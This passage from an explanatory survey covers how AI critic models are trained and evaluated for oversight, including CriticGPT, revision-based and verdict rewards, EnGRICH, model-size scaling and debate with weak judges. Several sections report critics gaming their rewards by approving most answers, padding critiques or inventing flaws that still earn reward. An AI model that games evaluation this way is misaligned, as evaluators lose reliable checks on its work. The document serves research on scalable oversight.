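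Checking critiques can also be slow, and *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that rating a critique of a short argument took about 5 to 15 minutes. The model-written critiques in this dataset were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the raters wrote themselves were almost always strong. A scoring model trained on it could therefore do well just by recognizing who wrote each critique, even if it couldn't judge arguments.

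Training a model only to imitate human critiques may help it little, even when the critiques are good. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on 12,000 HelpSteer3 critiques and measured how often each picked the better of two answers, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.41% | 65.20% |
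| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for the right choice | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

Training the models to imitate human critiques made the smaller one slightly worse and the larger one about two points better. Rewarding a model for picking the right answer, without using any human critiques, worked better for both. EnGRICH got the best results, using the same 12,000 critiques. An existing language model turned them into lists of points that a good critique should cover. A helper model learned from these lists to write new ones from a question and two answers, so it could also supply lists for examples that had no human critique. When the critic chose the right answer, it earned an extra reward for covering the listed points correctly. The human critiques therefore contained useful information that the models had not learned through imitation. These figures measure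 how well a model chooses between answers, so they could miss improvements in the wording of its critiques.

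## Training a critic with rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a critic to do more than imitate critiques written by labelers. The critic writes its own critiques, each one gets a score, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely, even if no labeler would have written them.

The reward is hard to compute because no simple program can check a critique the way one can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. Researchers have based the reward on people's rankings of critiques, on whether a critique leads to a better answer, and on its overlap with critiques that people wrote. Later sections cover rewards for critics of step-by-step mathematics and of stories.

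### Rankings by people

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used the standard RLHF pipeline, with critiques in place of answers, and added an initial step that the paper calls tampering. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. Most of the training data came from this step.

A critic learns little from a bug that every critic catches, so the contractors tested each new bug on a critic and had to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the research team. The team updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

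The same contractor then compared four critiques of the damaged code. Models wrote three, and the fourth was the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on an earlier section's questions about known bugs, nitpicks and invented problems, and on whether it missed another severe problem. Finally, the contractor judged how good each critique was relative to the others. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was more helpful.

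McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used it to train the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO raises the probability of critiques that score better than expected and limits how much each update can change the critic.

If the overall rating depended only on catching the inserted bug, a critic could score well by listing every problem it could think of, because a long list is more likely to include that bug. Contractors were therefore instructed to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks.

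### Why the critic needs known bugs

Suppose a contractor is comparing two critiques of an ordinary program. One contains a warning about an obscure behavior of a Python library, and the other a complaint about weak error handling. The contractor has to work out whether the warning is correct, how much the error handling matters, and whether both critiques missed something worse. Two contractors could easily reach different conclusions. If they have a description of a real bug in the program, they can start by checking which critique found it.

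Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code was better overall, but agreed significantly more often when the code contained an inserted bug with a description. Inserting bugs also ensures that the code has a serious flaw to find, which many unmodified answers lack.

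McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse at finding both inserted bugs and the natural bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's code. The likely reason is that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main results because GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this comparison.

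Training on known bugs also biases the critic toward the kinds of bugs that contractors insert. Those bugs were more severe and harder to spot than natural ones, and covered a different range of errors. During reinforcement learning, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT making fewer but more accurate claims, and partly to ChatGPT having had more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more natural problems and made fewer spurious claims. After the researchers added a search procedure, described in a later section, contractors reviewing code with natural bugs preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those from ChatGPT 62.7% of the time.

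### Rewarding a successful revision

Ranking critiques takes a lot of skilled labor, and McAleese and colleagues spent several months collecting their data. A less laborious approach gives the critique to the model that wrote the answer, has it revise the answer, and rewards the critic if the revision is better, so nobody has to judge the critique itself.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, tried this on dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. For each answer, a critic writes four critiques, and the answering model writes five revisions from each critique. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the original answer. It does so twice with the order swapped, since judge models can favor whichever text comes first or second. This produces ten comparisons for each critique, and the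 reward is their average:

$$\mathrm{CU}(c)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Yu and colleagues call this average critique utility. They collect all the rewards in advance and then move the critic toward a target distribution:

$$p^*(c)=\frac{p(c)\,\exp(\mathrm{CU}(c)/\beta)}{Z}$$

The original critic writes critique $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, if two critiques have utilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented figures), the ratio of the first critique's probability to the second's is multiplied by $e^{0.4/0.2}\approx 7.4$.

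Yu and colleagues compared this method with a more direct one, in which the same judge model picks the better of two critiques. The table shows the average utility of the critiques on new questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Critic | Before training | Trained on choices between critiques | Trained on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
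| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |

Training on a judge model's direct choices between critiques barely helped, which suggests that the judge's opinion of a critique poorly predicts the critique's effect. However, the test favors training on revisions because it measures nearly the same quantity that this training rewarded.

The scores before training also show a weakness in the reward. The answering models scored 72.6% when they revised their own answers without a critic, about the same as with an untrained critic. Much of a critique's utility can therefore come from giving the model a second attempt. The critic can be rewarded even when the answering model fixes a mistake that the critique never mentioned.

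### Critics that cannot tell right from wrong

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied revision rewards on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Their critic judges each step and the final answer, then gives advice, and a fixed answering model writes a revision. For the critic's initial training, they prompted a small model to write critiques and kept those that led to good revisions, instead of using human-written critiques.

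They tried three rewards based on the revision:

- *Revision right*: 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- *Improvement*: the revised answer's score minus the original's, so spoiling a right answer costs a point.
- *Correction bonus*: 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

None of these rewards produced a good critic. The first two made the critic too conservative, so the answering model spoiled fewer right answers but got little better at fixing wrong ones. The correction bonus made the critic too aggressive, so the answering model fixed more wrong answers, but the critic did little to keep it from spoiling right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

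The first two rewards failed in the same way, which makes sense because they rank the possible critiques of any given answer in the same order. A critique can't change the original answer, so for a given answer the improvement reward is the first reward minus a constant.

These rewards also give the critic little reason to reject a wrong answer that the answering model can't fix, because the final answer will be wrong and earn no reward whether the critic rejects or approves it. When the answer is right, approving it is safe, while objecting might lead the answering model to replace it with a wrong one. A critic that approves too many answers can therefore earn a reasonable reward.

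Tests on TheoremQA, a set of difficult questions that require applying theorems, show an extreme case. Qwen2.5-72B answered 21.38% of the questions correctly, so a critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.38% of the time. Xi and colleagues tested critics trained with Retroformer and CTRL, two earlier methods that reward only the revision. The critics' verdicts were correct on 21.38% and 21.13% of the answers, respectively.

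### Training the verdict first

The remedy in *Critique-RL* has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the revision doesn't count. In the second, it keeps this reward and also earns one for the revision:

$$r=r_{\text{refine}}+\beta_1\,r_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right, $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the verdict is correct, and $\beta_1$ is a weight. A penalty grows as the critic's probabilities move away from those it had at the end of the first stage, to keep it from losing its ability to judge answers while it learns to give better advice. Xi and colleagues give $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in their main description and 0.9 in an appendix, where they report that the results are not sensitive to it.

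The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Critic | Revised answers right | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

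Methods that reward only the revision made the critic's verdicts about as accurate as imitation did. Training with both stages made the verdicts about 16 points more accurate than imitation did and improved the revised answers by more than 4 points. Most of this benefit seems to come from rewarding the verdict at all, because skipping the first stage made the revised answers only one point worse.

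Removing both the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage hurt performance more on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The critic's share of correct verdicts there fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6%.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, the full method raised accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by an average of 9.02 points compared with using no critic. Xi and colleagues report the best results from each run, which may somewhat overstate the performance of all the trained critics. On TheoremQA with the large answering model, the new critic's verdicts were correct 46.6% of the time, more than twice as often as the other critics' verdicts, but a critic that rejected every answer would have been correct 78.6% of the time.

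This method requires knowing whether the original and revised answers are right. No program can check this for news summaries, so Xi and colleagues used a scoring model instead. The critic gives the summary a score from 1 to 10 and gets a higher reward the closer its score is to the scoring model's. Its average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. This shows that the critic can learn to predict the scoring model's scores, but it would also learn that model's mistakes.

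### Agreement with human critiques

A critic can give bad reasons for a correct verdict. This matters most for critics that pick the better of two answers, because a guess is right half the time. Rewarding only the choice reinforces whatever the critic wrote before a lucky guess. Li and colleagues designed EnGRICH to reward the reasons as well.

The previous section described how EnGRICH turns human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover, with a helper model that learns to write such lists itself. A second helper reads the critic's text and gives each point one of three labels. Suppose a point says that answer B's multiplication result is wrong:

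- If the critique says that B miscomputed the product, the label is *match*.
- If it says only that B is less detailed, the label is *missing*.
- If it says that B calculated the result correctly, the label is *incorrect*.

With $m$ matches, $u$ missing points and $e$ incorrect ones, the score is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. A critique with two matches, one missing point and one incorrect point scores $4/(4+1+2)\approx 0.57$. With two missing points and no incorrect ones, it would score $4/6\approx 0.67$.

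The critic's total reward is $1+\lambda q$ if it chooses the better answer, where $\lambda$ is the weight on $q$. It gets 0 for choosing the worse answer, however good its points are, and −1 if its output has the wrong format.

When all eight of the critic's attempts at a question choose the worse answer, they earn the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. EnGRICH then shows the critic one of its failed critiques with the labeled points and asks it to try again, without revealing which answer is better. If the new attempt chooses correctly, it replaces the failed one.

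The helper that writes the lists keeps learning during training. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, it gets a higher reward when critiques that led to the right choice score higher on its list than critiques that led to the wrong one.

Critics trained with EnGRICH chose the better answer more often and also wrote better critiques. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Li and colleagues measured how often the critic chose correctly but wrote an unreliable critique, meaning one that shared at most half of its core arguments with the human critique. This happened in 17.1% of cases with the full method and 25.8% without the reward for covering points. Some improvement on this measure is expected, since the method trains the critic to agree with human critiques.

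A more independent test used the critics to train a separate model that answers questions. That model initially scored 84.8% on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response follows its instructions. Training with the EnGRICH critic raised the score to 87.1%, while training with a critic rewarded only for its choices lowered it to 83.7%.

The score $q$ covers only the one to five points on each list. If a critic invents a flaw unrelated to these points, its score doesn't change. Finding a real flaw that the list omits also earns nothing, so some of the limits of imitation remain.

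### A worked example

An invented problem shows how these rewards differ. A shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. The right answer is $33, because the reduced price is $30 and the tax is $3. The wrong answer, $34, comes from subtracting 10% from 25% and taking 15% off the original price.

Each answer has two candidate critiques:

- *A, on the wrong answer*: "Wrong. The tax applies to the $30 price, so you can't subtract the percentages." The answering model changes its answer to $33.
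- *B, on the wrong answer*: "Wrong. The explanation is hard to follow." The answering model rewrites the explanation but still gets $34.
- *C, on the right answer*: "Right. It adds the tax to the reduced price." The answer stays the same.
- *D, on the right answer*: "Wrong. The tax should be 10% of $40." The answering model ignores the false complaint and keeps $33, but adds a sentence explaining the tax.

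For the preference reward of Yu and colleagues, suppose the judge model prefers all ten revisions after A and six of the ten after B, because the new explanation reads better. After C, it calls all ten ties. After D, it prefers the longer explanation four times and calls the other six ties. The last column uses a verdict weight of 0.2 and omits the penalty for drifting from the first stage.

| Critique | Human ranking | Revision right | Correction bonus | Revisions preferred | Revision and verdict |
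|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (finds the mistake) | Higher | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B (vague) | Lower | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C (approves) | Higher | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| D (invents a mistake) | Lower | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The human column has no numbers because a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. A contractor who has a description of the mistake can easily rank A above B. The right answer has no known mistake to compare against, so the contractor has to check the tax rule before ranking C above D.

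Every reward scores A above B, but the rewards disagree on C and D. The two that depend only on whether the revision is right score C and D equally, so the critic loses no reward for inventing a flaw if the answering model ignores it. The preference reward favors the false complaint, because a critic that honestly approves a good answer can expect little more than a tie. The verdict reward scores C higher by 0.2.

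EnGRICH would read both answers together and write one critique. Suppose the two points on its list are that the first answer wrongly subtracts the percentages and that the second correctly taxes the reduced price. A critique that combines A and C matches both points and chooses the second answer, so it earns $1+\lambda$. A critique that combines B and D misses the first point and gets the second one wrong. If it still chooses the second answer, it earns 1, the reward for the choice alone. If the better critique also falsely claimed that the second answer left out the dollar sign, it would still earn $1+\lambda$, because neither point mentions dollar signs.

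## How critique ability changes with model size

Larger models write better critiques, but they also write better answers, with fewer and subtler flaws. A developer who plans to use critics on the next generation of models needs to know whether critiques or answers improve faster.

Let $h(c,a)$ be the share of flawed answers from a model of size $a$ for which a critic of size $c$ writes a helpful critique. This share should rise with $c$ and fall with $a$. When one model of size $s$ writes both the answers and the critiques, making it larger changes both at once:

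$$\frac{d}{ds}h(s,s)=\frac{\partial h}{\partial c}+\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}$$

The first term is positive and the second is negative. If the sum is negative, critics fall behind the answers they have to check.

Self-critique matters most here because the strongest available model has no stronger model to check it. Recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding it, so a model may be able to find mistakes in its own answers. But a model that understood its mistake could perhaps have avoided it, so only measurement can show whether self-critique works.

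### Five models in 2022

Saunders and colleagues compared five pre-trained models. They could not rank the models by number of parameters, because the models also differed in other ways, such as their pre-training data. Instead, they used each model's loss on held-out examples of the human-written fine-tuning data, and counted lower loss as larger scale. They measured loss in nats per token, where a loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave each token a probability of about one half.

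Among directly comparable models, loss closely tracked the number of parameters. Still, developers can't use the results to predict how much ten times more parameters would help. The fine-tuning data also included critiques, so a low loss reflects some skill at predicting what labelers would criticize.

Saunders and colleagues had models of different sizes critique their own answers, and labelers judged the critiques. The share of helpful critiques rose with model size, even though larger models gave more perfect answers, which the models still had to critique and no critique could improve. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers. The share of helpful critiques also rose with model size when the researchers counted only answers in which a labeler had found a flaw.

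Critics of each size also critiqued answers from models of each size. Larger critics did better on answers from the same model. For a given critic, answers from larger models were harder to critique, even among answers in which a labeler had found a flaw, so their flaws were harder to point out as well as rarer. When the critic and answering model grew together, the critic still did better.

Counting only answers with a known flaw biases the sample toward flaws that people can find. The trend is therefore weak evidence about the flaws people miss, which are the ones evaluators most need a critic to find. The training data also contained more critiques of larger models' answers, although Saunders and colleagues thought this made little difference.

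Size also determined whether a model could use a critique. The larger models improved their own answers by refining them, with or without a critique. The smaller models gained little or nothing from refinement, and did especially badly when they had to rewrite an answer from a critique and could not keep the original.

The results on four artificial tasks were less clear. A program can check every answer and critique in these tasks, so labelers' mistakes play no part:

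- *Addition*: add two six-digit numbers. A critique names a wrong digit and corrects it. For 505579 + 900050, a model answered 1505629, and the critique says that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.
- *3-SAT*: the formula task described earlier, in which a critique names a clause that the answer makes false.
- *Alphabetizing*: a critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order.
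- *Reading comprehension*: answer several multiple-choice questions about a passage. A critique names a question with a wrong answer and gives the right one.

In the artificial tasks, larger models were generally better at critiquing their own incorrect answers, but the trend was less consistent than in summarization. Differences in training data may explain some of the inconsistency. Every summarization model learned from the same data, while each model in the artificial tasks learned to critique the mistakes of its own earlier version, so models of different sizes learned from different mistakes.

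Saunders and colleagues warned that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning on both the answers and the critiques, which could teach the answering model to avoid only the flaws its critic can explain. They also saw no sign that the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it narrowed in larger models.

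### Where small models only guess

A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, got a more discouraging result from models with no critique training. They collected 3,000 answers, 1,000 each for school mathematics problems, programming tasks, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A critic saw a few examples, reasoned about an answer, and then judged it correct or incorrect.

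On mathematics and misconceptions, every model of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing. Only the largest version of Google's PaLM-2 did clearly better. Google labels these models by size from XXS to L and does not publish parameter counts, so the threshold can't be expressed in parameters. On code, even the largest PaLM-2 judged only 54.14% of the programs correctly, barely better than guessing. Luo and colleagues note that expert programmers also find it hard to judge code without running it, and they expected a code interpreter to help considerably.

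Self-critique improved with model size on mathematics but stayed near chance on misconceptions at every size. Luo and colleagues suggest that this depends on the cause of the mistake. A model can catch a calculation error on a second look, but if it has learned a misconception, it will apply the same misconception when it checks its answer. A larger critic doesn't help if it has learned that misconception too.

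Luo and colleagues scored only the critic's final verdict. In one example, a customer buys two four-packs of razors at $4 each, with one pack free and a $2 coupon. PaLM-2 answered that each razor costs 75 cents. Its critique then pointed out that the answer had ignored the free pack and gave the correct price, 25 cents. The critique would have earned the same score if it had rejected the answer for a nonsensical reason. Luo and colleagues defend this shortcut by citing evidence that models with accurate reasoning also tend to give accurate final answers. Li and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, suggest that one can occur without the other.

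The study by Luo and colleagues contradicts the 2022 one by Saunders and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two used different methods. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on thousands of human critiques, while Luo and colleagues only prompted theirs. Luo and colleagues also chose wrong answers that a model was likely to mistake for correct ones, such as the most common wrong answer or a program that passed most of its tests. They asked models to judge whether an answer was flawed at all, which is harder than finding a flaw in an answer that is known to have one.

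### How much size training can replace

A developer who wants better critiques can train a critic or wait for a larger model. McAleese and colleagues estimated how much larger a model would need to be to match the gains from training CriticGPT. They trained models of several sizes in the GPT-4 family, measuring size by pre-training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. At every size, contractors preferred the trained critic's critiques to those from prompted ChatGPT, and the trained critic missed far fewer inserted bugs.

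ChatGPT also missed fewer bugs as it got larger. By extending that trend until ChatGPT caught as many bugs as CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need around 30 times more pre-training compute to catch up. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The trend continues well beyond the largest model they measured.
- Nothing else about ChatGPT changes, including its training data and methods.
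- Inserted bugs are a fair test. Contractors designed many of them to get past ChatGPT, which probably makes it look worse than it would on a random sample of bugs.

The figure doesn't apply to natural bugs, where CriticGPT's advantage was less clear. It is better read as the benefit of training on the same kind of bug that appears in the test than as a general measure of the benefit of critique training.

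Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in open models. Their trained 7-billion-parameter critic beat an untrained 70-billion-parameter critic from the same family. As in their other tests, they scored the critics on nearly the same quantity that the training had rewarded. In both projects, training the critic made more difference than a large increase in size, so comparing critics of different sizes is informative only if they had the same training.

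### Stronger answers, subtler errors

The most thorough recent comparison of model sizes covers verdicts on reasoning problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each check answers from all 15 models. The problems covered mathematics, factual knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model reasoned in writing before giving its verdict, but only the verdict counted.

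Checking models usually accepted correct answers from any model, but their ability to reject wrong answers depended heavily on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors did not simply come from harder problems.

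Zhou and colleagues then had another model look for surface errors, such as a solution that contradicts itself. These became rarer as the answering models got stronger. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so each later step looks fine. This effect is the negative term in the formula, measured with the critic held fixed, and it is large in this example.

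A larger critic helped on some problems but not others. Across all problems, models that were better at solving them were also better at checking answers, and on problems of medium difficulty the relationship was almost linear. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off at around 65%, where guessing gives 50%, and on hard problems in the other two areas it hardly improved at all. This is probably because a checking model often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found an error in the model's own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

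On hard problems, stronger models made errors that were harder to catch, and larger critics caught few more of them. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter checking model with GPT-4o brought little benefit on these problems or on answers from strong models. These results are less encouraging than those of the 2022 study, but the models had no special critique training, and a verdict doesn't capture what a person might learn from the critique.

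Zhou and colleagues report that the pattern also held for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, although the extra reasoning did help these models check answers. Xi and colleagues paired their trained critic with a reasoning model of about the same size. The reasoning model's accuracy rose by only 2 points, from 84.6%, on a standard set of competition problems, but from 21.63% to 30.38% on the harder TheoremQA questions.

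*MM-CRITIC* (2025) reports that, on questions involving images, larger models consistently judged answers more accurately than smaller models in the same family. Most models below about 30 billion parameters did poorly, and the paper suggests that this size may be a threshold. Gemma-3-27B is slightly smaller but did well, with 78.3% of its verdicts correct, so the threshold is approximate at best. The most accurate verdicts came from o4-mini, while Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the critiques with the highest scores.

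### What a larger critic adds to a revision

A larger critic may find more errors without improving the final answer. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) separately varied the sizes of the models that wrote, critiqued and revised an answer. The critic's size made the least difference on every benchmark. Even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters was better than no critic, by about 10 points on a meeting-planning task.

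The researchers compared sample critiques from the 0.6-billion-parameter critic and a 32-billion-parameter one. The two critics usually gave misleading advice in the same cases. The large critic's main advantage was that it caught errors the small one missed.

That may matter little to a model that only needs a nudge to reconsider its answer. It probably matters much more to an evaluator, who has to find any errors the critic leaves out.

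Larger critics can also write critiques that call for changes the revising model can't make. In an example from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), two critics of different sizes critiqued the same martial-arts story, and the same 8-billion-parameter model revised it using each critique.

| Critic | Quality of the critique | How far the revision followed it |
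|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.33 | 8.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.00 | 3.50 |

The smaller critic suggested local changes. The larger one suggested redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together, but the revising model adopted only scattered pieces of this plan. The researchers picked cases with this mismatch, so we can't infer from this example how common it is. But the example illustrates a problem with judging critics only by the revisions made from their critiques, as some of the rewards in the previous section do. This critic would score lower because of a weakness in the revising model.

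### Weak critics for stronger models

People will increasingly have to supervise models that outperform them, so some researchers study this situation by pairing a weak critic with a strong answering model. Xi and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter critic could improve a 72-billion-parameter model's answers, though by less than it improved smaller models' answers.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak critic doesn't need to solve the problem to help a stronger model. It may be enough to point out a missing condition or suggest checking a boundary case, because the stronger model can work out the rest. In two of their tests, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) critiqued answers from Phi-4 (14 billion), and Phi-4 then revised them. In a third, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics.

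When the strong model got one attempt, the critique raised its accuracy from 61.61% to 72.11% on IFEval, the instruction-following test described earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.51% to 51.99%. On mathematics, it rose from 71.67% to 75%, a gain of two problems out of 60.

Jin and colleagues also let the model make up to 16 attempts and counted a question as solved if any final answer was right.

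| Attempts | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 answers, no critique | 83.84% | 77.82% | 86.67% |
| 8 answers, each critiqued and revised | 86.36% | 88.05% | 85.00% |
| 16 answers, each critiqued and revised | 90.40% | 90.76% | 90.00% |
| 16 answers, all revised from one harmful critique | 83.33% | 87.99% | – |
| 16 answers, all revised from one good critique | 92.42% | 90.94% | – |

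Each critiqued attempt requires the strong model to write two answers, so the fairest comparison is between the first two rows. In that comparison, the gain is large on IFEval, small on GPQA Diamond, and absent on mathematics. The GPQA figures are hard to interpret because the questions are multiple choice, so a critique that merely makes the model switch options raises the chance that one of many attempts is right.

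The last two rows reuse a single critique for every answer. Jin and colleagues chose a harmful critique that had turned a right answer wrong and a good critique that had turned a wrong answer right. On GPQA Diamond, whether revision helped depended on which critique was used. On IFEval, even the harmful critique led to scores about 10 points higher than no critique, so much of the gain there may come from the second attempt rather than the critique's content. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the two effects.

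They then trained the strong model to answer without a critique as it would with one. For each useful critique, the model that sees the critique acts as the teacher, and the same model without it learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% during training. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the last round.

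To select useful critiques, Jin and colleagues kept only those that led to a correct revision and met a standard of relevance. They present the method as a way to supervise a model when reliable labels are unavailable, but checking the revisions requires knowing which answers are correct. On a task where nobody can tell whether an answer is correct, a developer would need another way to discard misleading critiques.

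### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A strong model can act on a weak critic's advice, but human evaluators face the opposite arrangement, in which a strong model writes both the answer and the critique and the evaluator has to decide which is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this arrangement with weaker models as judges. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

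In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

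| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 (logic) | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

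The first three gains were statistically significant, and they came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this ability can't explain why the pairings differed. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

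Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure from the programming problems. In the success, the proposer had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Its code rejected only totals smaller than $n$. Without a critic, the judge approved the code after going through the sample cases. The critic pointed out that the total is always at least $2n-1$. The judge worked this out for itself and tried three nodes with a total of 3. The code would accept this case even though the minimum is 5, so the judge rejected the code.

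In the failure, a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge made a table of checks that included zero, but the judge relied on a special case that the code did not contain and confidently dismissed the critic's objection.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the judge saw only the solution and that message, its verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94–99% of cases in the three successful pairings. Replacing the critic with a second independent proposer did not beat debate on code, so the benefit does not seem to come just from extra computation.

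Judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of the critic, so a developer could have obtained labels of nearly the same quality by asking the critic for its verdict. A judge is useful if the critic might mislead or make mistakes the judge can notice. This setup did little to test either possibility because each critic argued for the position it had chosen.

The evidence also comes from only five pairings. The two conditions were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The gain for the first Qwen pairing shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. All the judges were models, so it's unclear how often a person would check a critic's claim instead of summarizing it.

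Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers run a small trial on examples with known answers before relying on critics for any new kind of task. The trial should measure whether the critic's verdicts are more accurate than the judge's, and someone should read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

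## How many critiques to show, and which

A critic model can write as many critiques of an answer as a developer asks for, but an evaluator has to check each one. While building CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain a nitpick. Models that caught more real bugs also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

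Suppose each comment on a program independently has a 20% chance of pointing out its one serious bug and a 30% chance of being false. Four comments catch the bug 59% of the time and eight catch it 83% of the time, but the average number of false comments doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. Each additional comment raises the chance of catching the bug by less than the one before, but adds just as much work for the evaluator. Real critics probably do worse because their comments tend to repeat each other.

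### Precision and recall

Two quantities borrowed from the study of search engines describe the trade-off:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct critiques shown}}{\text{all critiques shown}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{real flaws pointed out}}{\text{all real flaws in the answer}}$$

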